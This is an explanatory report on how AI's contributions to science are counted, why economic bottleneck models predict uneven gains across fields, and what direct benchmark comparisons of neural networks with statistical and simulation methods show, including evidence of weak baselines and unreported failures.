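# Uneven gains from AI across the sciences, and how the results are counted

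## What counts as a concrete scientific result of AI

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) in nearly every field. They use it to predict quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, to search the literature and write analysis code, and increasingly to run large parts of a project with little human direction. Some of this work has produced concrete results. The best known come from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Mathematicians, chemists and drug companies also have results of their own, but other fields have far fewer.

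The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. It also described the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. Both statements can be true because a paper can mention AI without reporting a confirmed discovery. Much of the argument over what AI has done for science comes from people using the same word to count different things.

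### Capabilities, outputs, outcomes and productivity

A capability is something a system can do under test conditions. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. On ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models in Stanford HAI's survey beat human chemists on average, though they struggled with some basic tasks. The test produced no new chemistry, because the answers were already known.

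A discrete output is a single result that someone can name, date and check, such as a proof, a solved structure or an approved drug. Stanford HAI lists several from systems in which AI agents divide the work: two new cancer drug targets from OriGene, five new metal-organic frameworks (a kind of porous crystal) from MOFGen, and a new light-absorbing molecule from ChemCrow.

An outcome is a change outside the laboratory, such as a patient being helped or a material being put to use. Many outputs never lead to one. For example, a cancer drug target is a molecule in the body that a future drug might act on, and identifying one does not help patients until someone finds and tests that drug.

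An aggregate productivity effect is a change in the total output of a field, firm or economy per unit of input, measured across all its work. A list of discrete outputs cannot establish one, however long it is, because it omits the resources used and the other projects left undone. Estimates of time saved cannot establish one either. Collaborators of the company Edison Scientific judged that a single run of its research agent, which lasts up to 12 hours, was equivalent to about six months of research. If they are right, one kind of task has become much faster, but the estimate does not show whether their laboratories finish more research in a year.

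"Discovery" is harder to define, and people use it for any of the first three. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reserves it for new explanatory understanding. On that definition, a model that correctly forecasts how tightly a protein binds a drug, without showing which molecular interactions cause the binding, is a technical achievement but not necessarily a discovery, though many chemists would still find the forecast useful. The term "discrete output" avoids this disagreement because it requires only that the result be identifiable and open to checking.

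### Four questions to ask of any count

A hypothetical company uses a model to predict 1,000 molecules that might slow a disease. Its chemists make 100 of them, ten of those work in cells in a dish, and one enters a clinical trial. The press office could truthfully base a headline on any of these four numbers.

| Headline | Unit | Who validated it | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI finds 1,000 potential drugs" | A prediction | Nobody outside the model | Every molecule the model scored, probably unpublished |
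| "AI designs 100 new compounds" | A substance in a vial | The company's chemists | 1,000 predictions |
| "One in ten AI molecules works" | Activity in cells | The company's biologists | 100 compounds made |
| "AI-designed drug reaches patients" | A trial that has begun | A regulator, on whether the risk is acceptable | 1,000 predictions, or 10 active compounds |

The unit being counted deserves attention first because the largest count goes with the weakest claim. The last headline reports the start of a trial, which is evidence only that the molecule was worth testing in people. Although that sounds like an outcome, the company has not yet helped any patients.

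A result must be validated before its field accepts it, and it matters who does the validating. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) warns of a loop in which one system proposes a hypothesis, chooses the experiment, interprets the data and then grades its own conclusion. Adding a second reviewer or repeating the experiment may not solve this, because two AI reviewers can run on the same underlying model and a repeat experiment can reuse the same protocol, including its mistakes. The paper also treats novelty, importance and validity as separate judgements, so a result can pass one and fail the other two. For example, a valid claim may be new to the model but decades old in the literature.

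The denominator is the number of attempts or candidates from which the reported successes came. In the example, ten active molecules are 10% of those the chemists made and 1% of those the model predicted. Both figures are correct, but neither is quite the model's success rate. The 1% is a minimum, because nobody tested the other 900 molecules. The 10% may be too high, because chemists with time to make only 100 molecules would sensibly start with the ones that looked best. Real reports often omit the denominator, so readers cannot tell ten hits out of 100 from ten out of 100,000.

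Attribution is the judgement of how much of a result is due to AI and how much to people, earlier literature or other methods. It needs a baseline, which is the existing method or practice the AI is compared with. If the company's chemists, picking 100 molecules in their usual way, would have found six active ones, the model's contribution at this stage is four extra hits, not ten. If they would have found ten, the model added nothing except perhaps speed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, asks for comparisons with human experts, random search and other algorithms. People tend to forget random search, which can do very well when active molecules are common.

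Researchers can measure a baseline, but they have to infer the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. The counterfactual may extend well beyond the step where the AI was used. If the invented company can afford only one trial a year, it would have started one this year with or without the model, so the model has not changed the number of trials. The model may still have done some good if its molecule is better than the one the chemists would have sent forward, but counting trials cannot show that.

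Human help also makes it harder to determine how much AI contributed. King, a computer scientist at Cambridge and Chalmers, wants a record of who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, repaired the failures and interpreted the result. King also wants each human intervention weighed by its importance, since supplying the decisive idea matters more than replacing a bottle of reagent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the usual descriptive credits will not be enough when several agents at several institutions handle different stages, and it proposes numerical, machine-readable records of each contribution. Most published results include no such record, so attribution is generally the least certain of the four answers.

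*Kosmos* (2025), which describes the Edison Scientific agent mentioned above, reports seven discoveries in metabolomics (the study of the small molecules in living things), materials science, neuroscience and statistical genetics. Three reproduce findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the agent did not open during its runs, and the other four are new. The count is therefore seven if it includes every correct finding, but four if it includes only those that add to knowledge.

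The three reproductions are in one respect the better evidence, because people had already reached the same findings independently. But King is right that rediscovery can show competence but not creativity, since the answer may have been in the system's training data. That worry applies more to the findings already in preprints than to the unpublished ones. The denominator here would be all the findings the agent generated, from which its makers chose these seven to highlight.

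### Three ways of checking

Most results that people credit to AI are tested by proof checking, laboratory experiments or clinical trials. These methods differ greatly in speed and in how much a pass establishes.

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the work of checking a result. The mathematician or the AI writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that the proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms. A pass almost settles that question, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates these two questions and describes other ways to go wrong. For example, an author can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one will still display its check marks.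 A separate command exposes the gap by listing every axiom behind a proof.

The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. In its strictest procedure, meant for the riskiest cases, a trusted person writes out the theorem. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it with Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves that theorem and not an easier one. The result still depends on the person having written the theorem correctly.

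A **laboratory experiment** can validate a result to different degrees. It needs a negative control, which gives the background reading when nothing should happen, and a positive control, which confirms that the set-up can detect an effect. It also needs repeats, and King distinguishes between kinds. Measuring the same sample twice reveals the noise in the instrument, while preparing a fresh sample tests whether the effect was peculiar to the first one. Running the same robot with the same software again shows only that the robot is consistent. Repeating the experiment at another site with different equipment and people gives stronger evidence. "Validated in the laboratory" can mean any of these, so readers need the details to judge the claim.

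**Clinical trials.** A drug goes through trials in people in three phases before a regulator decides on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the usual pattern in a guide for patients, the FDA's *Step 3*:

- Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients for several months, mainly to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects.
- Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients, for anything from several months to two years. It looks at efficacy and side effects, but it is too small to show that the drug is beneficial.
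- Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and is meant to show whether the drug actually benefits them.

Most drugs that enter Phase 1 never complete all three trial phases. When one does, the company files an application containing all its data. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that an agency review team then decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The three phases take very roughly two to seven years in total, and laboratory and animal studies come before them. A molecule that a model proposed in 2025 could hardly have reached approval by the end of 2026, however good it was, so the lack of approved drugs from the newest models is weak evidence against them.

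The standard for approval also changes. In its guide, FDA still asks companies for two large controlled trials before they apply. In February 2026, two senior officials announced that the default would now be one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Draft guidance on when one trial is enough followed in June, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals*). Practice had been moving that way for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. Anyone comparing AI-designed drugs approved in 2028 with older drugs approved in 2010 will have to allow for the fact that the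 approvals may rest on different amounts of evidence.

### What "uneven" can mean

People who call AI's gains uneven may have any of three patterns in mind.

Stanford HAI found AI's clearest breakthroughs in structural biology, physics, chemistry and materials science, which it describes as having strong existing data infrastructure. Ecology lags behind other parts of biology, in part because its data are sparse, lack a standard format and lean towards species that are already well studied.

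Gains from AI also differ between tasks within a single field. In Earth science, weather forecasters can train models on decades of consistent global records, and several AI models are now part of working forecast systems. Climate modelling lags, Stanford HAI explains, because it concerns conditions decades ahead that lie outside anything in the training data. Forecasters also learn within days whether a forecast was right, while climate projections take far longer to check. In biology, similarly, genetic sequences are abundant, but data on how living systems respond to experimental interventions remain scarce.

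AI's gains can also differ between stages of one research pipeline. AI can propose thousands of candidate drugs, but the trials are as long and costly as before. Stanford HAI calls this gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test a recurring theme across the sciences it surveyed, and adds that scientists are unlikely to spend money testing an AI-generated hypothesis without some reason to expect a result. A field can therefore have a very capable model but few discrete outputs.

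Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI's Role in Scientific Discovery* suggests that, even within biology, AI's real successes cluster where data is "clean and verifiable", and that adoption stalls in messier work such as generative design or in heavily regulated settings. This is a hypothesis from informed people and not yet a finding, because the study is still under way, with interviews running through September 2026 and a report due late that year. The hypothesis is consistent with Stanford HAI's observation about data infrastructure.

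Recent progress in mathematics suggests that verifiability may matter at least as much as clean data, since the field has no equivalent of the weather archive but its results can be checked easily and reliably. Stanford HAI, working from 2025 evidence, placed the long-standing conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős "well beyond current capabilities". By the following September, Renaissance Philanthropy was describing a recent wave of breakthrough results in mathematics.

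The measured unevenness between fields probably reflects both how much AI has helped each one and how long each takes to check its results. Fields that can check results quickly also count their successes soonest. A good AI-generated idea about dementia might not be tested in a trial for ten years, and it won't be counted as a success before then.

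## Economic models of why some fields gain more than others

Slow validation delays the count of successes and also slows the research itself, because scientists often need one result before they can start on the next step. Economists call a step a bottleneck if AI does not speed it up and it therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Several have modeled how bottlenecks limit what AI can do for a field, and their models give a fairly simple reason why mathematics should gain more than drug development. Economists agree much less about how bottlenecks will affect growth in the whole economy.

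### Speeding up one step of many

A hypothetical drug programme takes ten years, three to discover a promising molecule and seven to test it. If an AI system makes discovery 100 times faster, that stage takes about 11 days, but testing still takes seven years. The whole programme then takes 7.03 years, which is about 1.42 times faster than before. Making discovery instantaneous would raise that only to 1.43. Halving the testing time and leaving discovery unchanged would help more, cutting the programme to 6.5 years.

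In another field, AI also speeds up work by 100 times, but it does so for 90% of the work. Nine years of a ten-year project shrink to 0.09 years and the tenth year is unchanged, so the project takes 1.09 years and finishes about 9 times faster. The AI is equally good in both fields, but the gains differ because it speeds up 30% of the work in one and 90% in the other.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the original time by a factor s, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the steps AI doesn't speed up take as long as before. In a real research programme, those steps may also get shorter, for instance if a better molecule needs a shorter trial.

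The same problem arises when AI increases the number of candidates. Suppose a company has ten candidate drugs a year, can afford to put two into trials, and wins approval for one in ten of those it tests. On average, it gets one approval every five years. If AI raises the number of candidates to 100 a year, the company can still run only two trials, so it still averages one approval every five years, and 98 candidates a year go untested instead of eight.

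Approvals rise only if the company picks better candidates or runs more trials. If the best two of 100 candidates succeed twice as often as the best two of ten, approvals double. But the company has to predict which molecules will work in patients to find those two, and a system that is good at generating molecules may be poor at this. The company could also spend its savings from discovery on a third trial each year, which would raise approvals by half.

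### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning to any field. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, divides the research on a problem into tasks. People can do all of them, but machines have taken some over. The machines include AI and also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses a machine for a task only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would, and it divides its money so as to make the fastest progress. The rate of progress is then:

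```
Ż/Z = ζ Z^(φ−1) D / [ γ (μ/M)^(θ/(θ−1)) + (1−γ) (w/H)^(θ/(θ−1)) ]^((θ−1)/θ)
```

- Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and Ż is its improvement per unit of time. Ż/Z is therefore a growth rate.
- D is the research budget.
- γ is the share of research tasks that machines perform, which leaves 1 − γ for people.
- M is the average productivity of the machines at their tasks, and μ is the price of machine time.
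- H is the productivity of a researcher, and w is the wage.
- θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It is always below zero here, and a lower value means stronger bottlenecks.
- φ sets how past progress affects future progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.
- ζ is a constant that sets the scale.

The denominator is an average cost of completing research tasks, so lowering it speeds up progress. AI can change γ by taking over more tasks and M by getting better at them. How much either change helps depends on θ.

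θ determines the kind of average that the model takes across tasks. If it were 1, that would be the ordinary average, in which excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count for most. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gave the example of cancer research with a productivity of one at every task. If researchers become infinitely productive at half the tasks, the ordinary average is infinite but the harmonic mean is only two.

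Some evidence supports the value of −1. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. However, they based their estimates on differences between researchers, not machines, so using the same value for AI is a reasonable but additional assumption.

The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task. Jones measures this as the percentage by which progress speeds up when machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do. In the model, this equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research and development (R&D) spending in US and OECD data, so the return is about a third of 1%.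 It is probably lower for AI, because much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials. It also falls as machines improve, because laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on tasks that have become cheap.

For large improvements, Jones calculates how many times faster progress would become if θ is −1 and machines take a third of spending:

| Change | Progress becomes faster by |
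|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive at half of those tasks | 1.44 times |
| Machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing all of them, at their present productivity | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over 25% of human tasks and are infinitely productive | 4 times |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and are infinitely productive | 225 times |

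The first figure is higher than Amdahl's law would give, since removing a third of a ten-year programme makes it only 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory in Jones's model gains another factor of 1.5 by moving the money it used to spend on machines to the tasks that people still do, for a combined factor of 2.25. Extra spending can't shorten some bottlenecks, such as following patients for two years.

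Jones also asks what it would take to make progress ten times faster, which is roughly the low end of the acceleration that came with the industrial revolution. However good AI was at the tasks it took over, it would have to take over at least about half of those that people now do. Machines would have to become 100 times as productive as they are now if AI took over 60% of the tasks, or ten times as productive if it took over 80%.

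The model therefore predicts the largest gains where AI can do nearly all of the work. Jones's examples are pure mathematics and software design, where almost every task is mental. Drug development and particle physics should gain less because they depend so heavily on experiments. On this view, AlphaFold2 made one important task vastly easier but left most of drug design as slow as before. That would fit the evidence that early drug research has not, so far, clearly responded to the new protein structures.

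Jones's historical evidence for strong bottlenecks is looser. A computer can run a regression in a minute or less that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet Jones doubts that economics now advances ten times faster. Many economists would probably agree, but Jones concedes that it is hard to say how to measure that progress.

All the multiples in the table describe an initial jump. Evidence on computer chips and on whole economies suggests that φ is below 1, which would make the longer-run gain in growth smaller.

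### AI as search through combinations

Jones takes the list of tasks as given and doesn't try to explain why AI is better at some than others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, suggest that much of frontier science is a search through combinations of existing ideas, and that AI helps by predicting which ones are worth trying. Scientists can form 2^A − 1 combinations from A ideas, which is over a million for 20 ideas and over a billion for 30. People use experience to search a tiny part of this space, while a model trained on enough past results can rank far more of it.

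Agrawal and colleagues expect larger gains in data-rich fields because a model learns from known cases and fills in the gaps between them, so it needs many known cases, real or simulated. They contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where the anomalies that might prompt a new theory are rare. Where data are thin, they think scientists will still rely mainly on judgement, which for them includes sensitivity to context and a sense of what might cause what.

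They also expect the gains to differ between stages of the work. Their model has four, which they illustrate with the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein:

1. In question generation, the team notices a problem, such as the lack of any known molecule that binds to the protein.
2. In idea generation, it combines existing knowledge to pick out a family of molecules that might work and to decide what would count as success.
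3. In design generation, it proposes particular molecules.
4. In testing, it finds out whether they bind.

Agrawal and colleagues see the greatest potential so far in design. The space of possible molecules or protein shapes is too large for a person to grasp, but there are often many examples to train a model on. AlphaFold2 is their main proof that AI can work in such cases.

AI helps researchers form questions in a subtler way. In one study, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan wanted to know what in a defendant's appearance predicted whether a judge would order detention before trial. Their algorithm found a pattern that a person would probably have missed, and altered mug shots in the direction that made release more likely. To turn the pattern into a hypothesis, people had to compare the two versions and name the differences, one of which was how "full-faced" the defendant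 looked.

In the model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain necessary over a horizon of about ten years, though they acknowledge that AI might eventually acquire it. Recent results in mathematics suggest that a large stock of data may not be essential either. With a program that can check any attempted proof, a system can learn which of its attempts succeeded, and this feedback may partly replace past examples.

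Agrawal and colleagues calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivities of the four stages, which makes bottlenecks weaker than in Jones's model. If design becomes ten times as productive and the other stages stay the same, total productivity rises tenfold, whereas a harmonic mean would cap the gain. But the other stages would not stay the same in the company with two trials a year, because ten times as many designs would compete for those trials. The share of designs that reached approval would fall to a tenth of its earlier level, cancelling the gain. The four-stage model is more useful for showing where AI helps than for predicting how much.

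There is some evidence that search and judgement work together. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research finding that AI sped up discovery at pharmaceutical companies most for drugs of medium novelty, and in companies with enough expertise to filter out false positives. The paper also describes a worry, known as the streetlight effect, that researchers will crowd into well-explored topics because AI works best there. If they do, some of the advantage of data-rich fields would come from scientists moving into them, perhaps away from more important problems.

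Their own model adds a commercial reason for caution. AI makes it easier for a company to combine distant ideas into a radical invention, but it also helps competitors overtake that invention sooner, so the invention earns profits for less time. Under some conditions, companies become more ambitious as AI takes over research tasks, but past a certain point they turn to smaller improvements.

### The dispute over economic growth

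Bottlenecks also arise between sectors. Faster progress in one field may do little for the whole economy if people spend most of their money on things that are hard to improve. Benjamin Jones uses the term "double bottleneck" for the case where slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the modern version of this argument in 2019. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation in both production and research. In their model, growth could explode if AI fully automated both, but if automation was only partial, the tasks that remained hard to improve could limit growth.

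Stanford economist Charles Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to put numbers on the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), which calls the slow tasks "weak links". Their central assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another, is 0.3. Any value below one makes every task essential. In their model, if AI became infinitely productive at everything software does now, which is about 2% of the US economy, output would rise by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by about 18%.

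Those are one-off gains from a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so that automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. When machines improve at the pace normal for US business since 1950, growth accelerates very slowly, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can do. This impossible result means that growth has become too fast for the model to describe.

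These figures are preliminary, and the historical ones rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". One historical result still seems fairly robust. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, or 57% under the most cautious assumptions they tried. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's finding that automating more tasks matters more than getting better at a few.

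*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which automating research sets off two feedback loops. Better technology in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where output becomes infinite at a finite date.

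Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when automation is fast, so the two findings are largely compatible. The slow result depends on machines continuing to improve at the ordinary business rate, and the fast result depends on recent trends in AI continuing and spreading to the tasks that people still do. Both sides would accept that growth depends heavily on whether some essential tasks will always require people. In Jones and Tonetti's version with such tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work.

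Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review growth models in which machines that can do all production work raise growth dramatically, but automating all research may not do so on its own. Korinek also worked on the six-year simulation, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

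The number of researchers a field can use at once may also be limited. Standard growth models assume that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible because a million AI researchers help only if someone can divide the work into a million useful parts and combine the results. The article says that automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that this limit weakens the usual argument for one.

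Even a modest acceleration would be important. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year has transformed living standards since 1870. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised that rate to 2.6%, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as well off as people today.

### What theory cannot settle

The equations give the effect of automating a given share of tasks, but researchers still have to measure that share. Jones proposes measuring it field by field with AI benchmarks such as PaperBench, whose designers divided the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system tested in 2025 scored 21%. An average score can mislead, though, because a 98% success rate that is excellent on an exam may be useless for a rocket. Researchers would also need to vary the effort put into different tasks to measure how strong the bottlenecks are in each field.

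Even for AI research, where good data exist, the answer is still very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more computers or people. This requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to get more research out of each unit of computing power. Sustained acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ about tenfold. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so the true uncertainty is larger.

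The list of tasks can also change, since new tools can create new work for researchers. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Benjamin Jones's paper, points out that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important work. Bottlenecks can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, and the FDA's move towards accepting a single large trial may turn out to be an example.

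National productivity figures will not help much in choosing between the models for some time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, the figures look the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep a few for ever.

Research may not even be what holds growth back. Most of these models assume that ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs more researchers, human or artificial. Teresa Fort and colleagues studied over four decades of data on US companies and found that, if anything, companies were getting more ideas for each dollar of research, and were as good as ever at turning ideas into growth. Something else was slowing growth at all of them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, suggests that the cause may be demographic change, regulation or the slower spread of ideas from leading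 companies to the rest. If that is right, national growth might hardly change even if AI made research much cheaper.

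## Direct comparisons of AI with older methods across disciplines

To use the economic models, researchers need to know how much better AI is at a task than the method it would replace. They can measure this by giving both methods the same problem and recording which does better and how much computing each needs. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 such comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025, covering 27 disciplines from astrophysics to finance.

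Manso and colleagues at MIT sort methods into three families. AI means neural networks. Traditional statistics covers other methods that learn patterns from data, such as logistic regression and random forests (which combine many decision trees). Scientific computing covers methods built on known laws, such as simulations of airflow. Random forests count as an older method here, although many people would call them AI.

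The main results come from the 1,122 comparisons, out of 2,507, in which AI replaced an older method outright. The older method was statistical in 825 of these and scientific computing in 297. Most of the 2,507 do not compare AI with an older method, and many compare two neural networks.

### Four outcomes

Manso and colleagues put each replacement into one of four classes:

- Performance prioritisation means that AI does better but costs more. In one paper, a neural network used health survey data to predict who was at risk of chronic disease. It was right 95% of the time, against 85% for a method that looks up the most similar known patients, but it took much longer to run.
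- Efficiency prioritisation means that AI is cheaper but does worse. A network that estimates the properties of gravitational waves ran about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, while the average error rose from 18% to 22%.
- Lose-lose means that AI costs more and does no better. A network that predicts the heat given off by spent nuclear fuel had an average error of 5.56, against 4.28 for a statistical method, and took about 32 times as long to train.
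- Win-win means that AI does at least as well and costs no more. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast would fit here. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, a Korean-language review of AI forecasting, its developers found it more accurate than the leading physical model on over 90% of 1,380 measures. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

The results depend heavily on what AI replaces:

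| AI replaced | Win-win | Better but costlier | Worse but cheaper | Lose-lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional statistics | 13.9% | 59.6% | 2.8% | 23.6% |
| Scientific computing | 41.1% | 6.7% | 44.8% | 7.4% |

Where the papers gave numbers, AI took about ten times as much computing time as traditional statistics on average and performed about 23% better. Compared with scientific computing, it took about 1/600 of the time. The second difference matters much more. A network that takes ten seconds is hardly a burden when a statistical method takes one, but a 600-fold saving cuts a month-long simulation to little more than an hour, which could change what scientists can attempt.

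The 26% average performance gain over scientific computing is harder to interpret. AI did worse in about half of those comparisons, so some large gains must outweigh many losses. The average also leaves out comparisons that gave no usable numbers, and it combines measures as different as classification accuracy and energy per atom.

AI has improved most against scientific computing, where the win-win share rose from 22.2% before 2012 to 30.5% in 2016–2019 and 49.5% in 2020–2024. AI still did worse in 41% of these comparisons in the latest period. Against traditional statistics, the lose-lose share has stayed between a fifth and a quarter since 2016.

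Scientists can also keep the older method and use AI for part of the work. Manso and colleagues found 79 such comparisons, a small sample, and 69.6% of them were win-wins. This may be because scientists add AI at the step that was slowing them down, or because the problems were easier.

### Separating the field from the baseline

Earth and space sciences had the highest share of win-wins and life sciences the lowest:

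| Field | Replacements | Win-win | Lose-lose | AI did better, compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and space | 193 | 38.3% | 8.8% | +8.4 points |
| Environment and agriculture | 33 | 27.3% | 6.1% | +21.0 points |
| Economics and finance | 134 | 24.6% | 21.6% | +4.5 points |
| Physical modelling | 369 | 21.7% | 21.7% | −9.3 points |
| Engineering | 59 | 15.3% | 39.0% | −17.0 points |
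| Other | 83 | 14.5% | 8.4% | +16.9 points |
| Life sciences | 251 | 8.0% | 23.5% | +0.5 points |

Part of the variation comes from the baselines. A field that relies on simulations will have more win-wins simply because AI usually needs less computation than a simulation. Manso and colleagues therefore calculate the win-win share each field would have if AI's win-win rate against each family of methods were the same in every field. In earth and space sciences, about 55% of the comparisons are with traditional statistics and 45% with scientific computing, so the expected share is 0.55 × 13.9% + 0.45 × 41.1%, or about 26%. The actual share is 12 points higher.

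Physical modelling, which includes physics, chemistry and materials science, has almost the same mix of baselines and so the same expected share, but its actual share was only 21.7%. The mix therefore cannot explain the gap between the two fields. Manso and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the structure of the problems, the maturity of the older methods or the data. The adjustment cannot separate these possible causes because it treats all simulations as the same kind of baseline.

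The table's last column applies the same adjustment to performance alone. By that measure, AI in the life sciences did better than the older method about as often as expected, though it rarely did so with little computing time. For a biologist whose experiments take months, a longer computer run may not matter much, so the 8.0% is poor evidence that AI works badly in biology. The count also weights every comparison equally, so an advance as large as protein structure prediction would count no more than a slightly better classifier.

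The differences are also less certain than the statistical tests imply, because the tests treat each comparison as independent. The average paper supplied about nine comparisons, presumably often using the same network and reflecting the same authors' choices.

### Weak baselines and missing failures

Manso and colleagues accept whatever baseline each paper used. Researchers who build a new network know how to get the best out of it and may put less effort into the method they hope to beat.

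In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked at how often researchers unfairly compare machine learning with standard programs that solve equations for fluids and related systems. Standard programs can run faster if users accept a less accurate answer. A fair test must therefore compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and it must use an efficient standard program for the problem. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

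A common mistake was to compare the network's speed with that of the highly accurate program that had generated its training data. Running that program on a coarser grid could make it a thousand times faster without any AI.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the standard method won in seven. One network's thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold, and another that had seemed a thousand times faster was actually ten times slower. The ten were mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so the proportion of losses is not an estimate for the whole field.

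They also found evidence that failures go unreported. Specialists know that physics-informed neural networks, a popular type, are slower than standard programs at this work. Yet in a random sample of 60 papers that used them on fluids, only seven reported how their efficiency compared with a standard program's. By contrast, of the 76 papers with a favourable result, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

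This matters for Manso and colleagues' dataset because they included only papers that reported both performance and cost. A paper that left out how slow its network was would have been excluded. The 600-fold saving over scientific computing is probably the figure most inflated by weak baselines, since a fairer test would often run the simulation faster at lower accuracy. The comparisons with traditional statistics may be less inflated, and many of them found AI worse on both performance and cost, which shows that researchers do publish some unfavourable results. But McGreivy and Hakim studied only fluids, excluded weather and ended their search in April 2023, so their 79% figure does not automatically apply to other fields.

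In their own check for selective reporting, Manso and colleagues found that papers were about as likely to give numerical costs when AI performed better as when it didn't. This suggests that performance had little effect on whether researchers reported costs, but the cost itself may have. AI cost no more than the older method in 35% of all replacements, but in 45% of those with numerical costs. The papers with numbers include slightly more simulations, which accounts for only about a third of that gap.

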